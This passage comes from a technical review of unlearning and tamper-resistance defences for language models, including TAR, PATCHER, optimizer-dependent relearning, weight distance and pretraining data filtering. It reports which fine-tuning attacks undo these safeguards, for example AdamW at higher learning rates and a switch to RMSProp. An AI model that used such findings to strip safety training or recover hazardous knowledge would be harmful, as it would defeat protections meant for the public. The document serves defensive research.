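- On WMDP, it also beat all three when the attacker trained repeatedly on 40 examples from the forget set, though the pure zeroth-order optimizer overtook it in longer attacks.
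- On TOFU, both the hybrid and the pure zeroth-order optimizer kept the forgotten answers less likely than Adam did as relearning continued.

These experiments changed more than the type of optimizer. For NPO on WMDP, the Adam runs lasted 150 steps at learning rates of at most 10⁻⁵, while the hybrid and zeroth-order runs could last 400 steps at rates of up to 5 × 10⁻⁵. The longer runs may have moved the weights farther, which alone might make relearning harder. Giving Adam the same number of steps and range of learning rates would help separate this effect from the optimizer's.

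In the MUSE timings, the hybrid took at most about a quarter longer than Adam. Its effect on general ability varies. For RMU on WMDP, the average score on three standard benchmarks fell from 53.4 with Adam to 48.9 with the hybrid and 41.5 with the zeroth-order optimizer alone. For NPO, the average rose, in the same order, from 33.1 to 35.9 and 41.1.

Lang and colleagues don't name the attacker's optimizer either. Their results show that the developer's choice of optimizer can affect relearning, but not whether the benefit is the same when the attacker uses SGD, Adam or Muon.

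### Training against a simulated attacker

TAR tries to prepare a model for longer attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues first make the model unlearn the hazardous material, then train it in two nested loops. Each outer step works as follows:

1. Starting from the current weights, the inner loop simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model for 64 steps.
2. At intervals during the attack, the method tests the copy on a separate batch of hazardous text and computes a gradient that would make its predictions more uncertain.
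3. The method discards the copy and applies these gradients to the original weights, together with a gradient that preserves performance on the retain set.

Applying the gradients in this way is an approximation. The exact calculation would have to track how each original weight affects all 64 steps of the attack, which would take far too much computation for a large language model.

The choice of loss in the second step mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximize the attacker's prediction error, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then quickly fell. Maximizing uncertainty instead kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack.

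The outer loop uses a variant of AdamW for 750 steps. The paper's main text doesn't name the inner loop's optimizer, but the implementation notes account for optimizers that store momentum or other running averages, so the simulated attackers were probably not limited to plain gradient descent.

Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions averaged 35% with TAR and 65% with RMU across the 26 test attacks. But TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated questions from 67% to 55%, and using it to train an 8-billion-parameter model took eight 80-gigabyte GPUs.

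The main weakness is that the model may resist only attacks similar to the simulated ones. Some test attacks fine-tuned the model first on harmless data and then on hazardous text. When the inner loop didn't include this sequence, those attacks raised biology accuracy to 59%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added it, the same attacks raised accuracy to only 30%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 45% to 35%. Developers can therefore patch a known weakness, but the earlier version had not prepared the model for a fairly simple variation.

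A software error revealed that TAR had overfit even to the order of examples in training. The data loader had not applied the random seeds that Tamirisa and colleagues chose, so the test attacks used example orders that had already occurred in training. After they corrected the error, TAR still resisted 500 steps consistently, but its resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the examples.

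When Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened the inner loop's simulated attack from 8 steps to 64, the real attacker's loss stayed high for more of a 1,000-step attack. In another of their tests, the loss never fell below 7 in 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Yet Rosati and colleagues' AdamW attack broke TAR in 66 steps at half that rate, so lengthening the simulated attack cannot make up for other differences between it and the real one.

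### Scaling up the simulation

Running a long simulated attack before every defensive step would take too much computation. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which reuses each attack many times. PATCHER aims to keep a model refusing harmful requests rather than remove knowledge, so its results are only indirect evidence about unlearning.

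PATCHER first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in its weights, δ. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to give safe replies both with and without this change:

defence loss = ½ × safe-reply loss(θ + δ) + ½ × safe-reply loss(θ)

The method repeats this cycle 15 times, simulating 4,500 attack steps in total. Running a new 300-step attack before each of its 15,000 defensive steps would require 4.5 million attack steps. PATCHER took 2.25 hours to train, compared with 1 hour for ordinary safety training and 2.5 hours for TAR.

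AdamW runs both the simulated attack and the defence, but the supporting theory assumes that the attacker uses plain gradient descent at the same learning rate as the simulation. The theory bounds the error in the defender's gradient relative to the gradient that would best prepare the model for the real attack:

relative error ≤ η M₋ T_real + η M₊ G (T_real − T_sim) + smaller terms

T_real and T_sim are the lengths of the real and simulated attacks, M₋ and M₊ are the largest curvatures of the harmful and safe losses, and G bounds the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. A longer simulation shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. The result guarantees progress only when the error is below 1. For a 2,000-step attack, the first term alone exceeds 1 unless the learning rate is below 1/(2,000 M₋), far lower than the 1/λ₁ that Tran and Woo assume. The bound is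 a reason to simulate more steps, but it does not guarantee protection against a strong attack with either gradient descent or Adam.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The standard attack fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps, apparently with AdamW, on 200 harmful examples and 800 maths problems. The table shows how often the resulting model fully complied with harmful requests, averaged over three sets of prompts.

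| Attacker's settings | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 51.1% | 20.9% | 59% |
| Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 57.3% | 44.7% | 22% |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 79.9% | 64.4% | 19% |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁴ | 70.2% | 59.1% | 16% |
| RMSProp | 55.7% | 44.9% | 19% |
| Muon | 7.1% | 4.0% | 44% |

RMSProp, a forerunner of Adam, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size but does not average the gradient itself. Switching to RMSProp had little effect on the model with ordinary safety training but more than doubled the compliance rate of the model with PATCHER. The defence seems to depend on details of AdamW, although the standard result is an average of five runs and the other results are reported without variation between runs.

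Doubling the learning rate was about as damaging as switching to RMSProp. The 300 simulated steps all used a rate of 10⁻⁵, so the model had never trained against the larger changes that a higher rate produces.

The low score under Muon is not evidence of strong protection, because ordinary safety training did almost as well. Muon may have barely trained either model at the chosen learning rate.

PATCHER's advantage also depends on which model judges the replies. The percentages in the table are based on judgments by one language model, Qwen3-Max. When four other language models judged replies after the standard attack, PATCHER still did better than ordinary safety training, but by 3 to 6 percentage points rather than 30. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, for example, the rates were 16.9% for PATCHER and 21.6% for ordinary safety training, and PATCHER's rate varied by 4.7 points between runs.

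*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* acknowledges the weakness to some optimizers and learning rates and suggests simulating a wider range of attackers. ResAlign did this for image generators by simulating both SGD and Adam. Evaluators would then need to test against at least one optimizer and a range of learning rates that were not used in training, because success against the simulated attackers could be more overfitting.

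### Redefining the delay bound for a rescaled gradient

Tran and Woo's theorem implies that the defender should raise the condition number of the Hessian, H, but Adam can undo much of this by rescaling the gradient. The defender could instead raise the condition number that remains after rescaling. The corresponding bound is derived from their proof and is not a published unlearning method.

Suppose the attacker divides each parameter's gradient by a fixed positive number, and D is the diagonal matrix of these numbers. As in Podorozhny's analysis, this is ordinary gradient descent in stretched coordinates, where the Hessian is

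H_D = D^(−1/2) H D^(−1/2)

The stretching does not change the loss at any point, so Tran and Woo's proof carries over. Let κ_D be the condition number of H_D. Under the same assumptions as the original theorem, and with a learning rate of one over the largest eigenvalue of H_D, each step removes at least a fraction 1/κ_D of the remaining loss gap. Tran and Woo's bound therefore becomes

0 ≤ delay ≤ κ_D (L₀ − L*)

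In the earlier valley with loss ½(1000x² + y²), starting at x = y = 1, the loss gap is 500.5 and the original bound is 500,500. Dividing each coordinate's gradient by its starting value, 1,000 for x and 1 for y, reduces the condition number to 1 and the bound to 500.5. In the rotated valley, the same rescaling hardly changes the bound.

A developer could use this to screen unlearning methods. A short Adam attack on the forget set would give realistic values for D, and the developer could then estimate the condition number with and without rescaling. If the condition number is large without rescaling but small with it, the model probably resists gradient descent much better than it resists Adam. The smallest eigenvalue would be hard to estimate, though, and for a neural network it may be zero or negative.

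A developer might also try to create valleys that run diagonally across many parameters, which Adam cannot straighten because it rescales each parameter separately. If the attacker trains only a final layer, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, rotating the features could be enough to do this. But the attacker could rotate them back, or use an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. A defence aimed only at Adam would repeat the mistake of planning for one optimizer.

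### Why Adam's changing rescaling makes the bound only a guide

For an optimizer without momentum, the single-step guarantee still holds when D changes, as long as the attacker also adjusts the learning rate to the new H_D. The largest κ_D during the attack would then give a valid bound. Adam doesn't meet these conditions, because it uses momentum and noisy gradients, and its learning rate usually follows a preset schedule.

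The largest κ_D can also make Adam look slower than it is. Suppose an attacker in the aligned valley has brought x down to 0.001 while y is still 1. Both gradients are then 1, so dividing by the current gradients changes nothing, and κ_D is back to 1,000. But x has almost reached its minimum, and Adam can keep moving y by its usual amount. Adam's running averages would delay this change in D, so κ_D also depends on how long the attack has run and on the settings β₁ and β₂.

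D also depends on the attacker's data and batch size, so an unlearned model has no single κ_D that a developer could publish as its resistance. The result is also only an upper bound. In the aligned valley, rescaling lowers the bound a thousandfold but reduces the actual delay, summed over the steps, only from about 750 to 500.5, because most of the delay comes from the high loss at the start.

A minimum number of steps would be more useful to the developer, and Adam's limited step size suggests a way to define one. Suppose the model still fails on the forget set as long as no parameter has moved by more than r. Adam moves each parameter by at most roughly η per step, so a successful attack needs at least about r/η steps. If r is 0.005, that is about 500 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 167 at 3 × 10⁻⁵. This argument does not depend on the condition number or assume a convex loss.

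Sharpness-aware unlearning could aim for this kind of protection if it limited the change in each parameter instead of the total length. Fan and colleagues write their objective in a form that allows this, though they use the total length by default. The simulated attacker's single step would then be

δ = r sign(g)

which is the same as a step of sign descent. For a small r, the method would approximately penalize the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which limits how much sign descent can achieve in one step.

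But a single simulated step cannot show that the model fails everywhere in such a large region, and nobody could check every combination of changes to billions of parameters. A developer could search the region with strong attacks, and each successful attack would put an upper limit on r. Finding no successful attack would be some evidence of resistance, but not a guarantee.

### Moving the weights away from the original model

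Siddiqui and colleagues reversed unlearning in image classifiers by fine-tuning on the retain set alone, and they also looked for ways to remove more of the information. A retrained model's accuracy on the forget set stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the unlearned models' recovery depended on traces that unlearning left behind.

Unlearned models tended to relearn more easily when their weights were close to the original model's, or when the two models had linear mode connectivity, meaning that performance stays similar along a straight line between their weights. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore used training methods that move the weights away from their original values while preserving performance on the retain set. The resulting models resisted relearning better than those produced by earlier methods.

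Something similar may have happened in Lang and colleagues' experiments. They found no linear connection between models unlearned with the zeroth-order optimizer and models unlearned with Adam, while models unlearned with the sign-based method remained connected to the Adam ones. This fits the idea that the zeroth-order optimizer found a substantially different solution, although the comparison does not include the original model.

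Distance from the original weights would not by itself slow Adam for long. By the earlier estimate, each AdamW step moves a billion-parameter model about 0.32 units, so an unlearned model 10 units from the original could return in about 32 steps if the gradients pointed straight back. A large distance is useful mainly as a sign that the old information is gone.

Distance from the original weights, or a lack of linear connectivity to them, can falsely suggest that a model has forgotten something. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, removes no knowledge and leaves the model's answers exactly the same. Yet the weights may end up far from their original values, and a straight line between the two versions may pass through models that perform badly. A method that optimizes directly for distance or a lack of connectivity could therefore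 score well without removing any information, so comparison with a retrained model is still necessary.

Chen and colleagues' experiments on TOFU give some evidence that removing information makes the attacker's choice of optimizer matter less. Under SGD, their weight-deleting method, FRP, looked about as resistant as RMU. But under AdamW at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, FRP's recovery score was only 0.075 above the retrained model's, compared with 0.508 for RMU.

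Removing or shifting weights can also damage the rest of the model. Tran and Woo saw this when they mixed too much random noise into a vision transformer. For large language models, the retain set would also have to cover a very wide range of abilities, and the model could lose abilities missing from it without the developer noticing.

### Leaving the information out of pretraining

Deep Ignorance (2025) avoids the problem by filtering text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. The paper reports training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning attacks of up to 10,000 steps on as many as 300 million tokens of related text, and filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

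Filtering is, in effect, exact unlearning done in advance. If the filter works, the released model is the retrained model, so it has no hidden traces that Adam could uncover faster than gradient descent. But an attacker can still teach the model the missing subject, and a better optimizer or learning rate can make this faster. Rosati and colleagues' fastest AdamW attack took only about 126 steps, while the developers had reported much longer attacks. Using the same data and learning rates in both tests would show how much of this difference comes from the attack.

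Filtering also requires the developer to know before pretraining which information to exclude. A new deletion request or a newly recognized hazard would require retraining from scratch. A filter can miss relevant documents or remove useful ones, and a model may be able to infer some of the missing facts from what remains. Deep Ignorance also reports that filtered models could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

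Developers can use unlearning to remove what filtering missed, though adding RMU helped only modestly in Glarou and Jaggi's small models.
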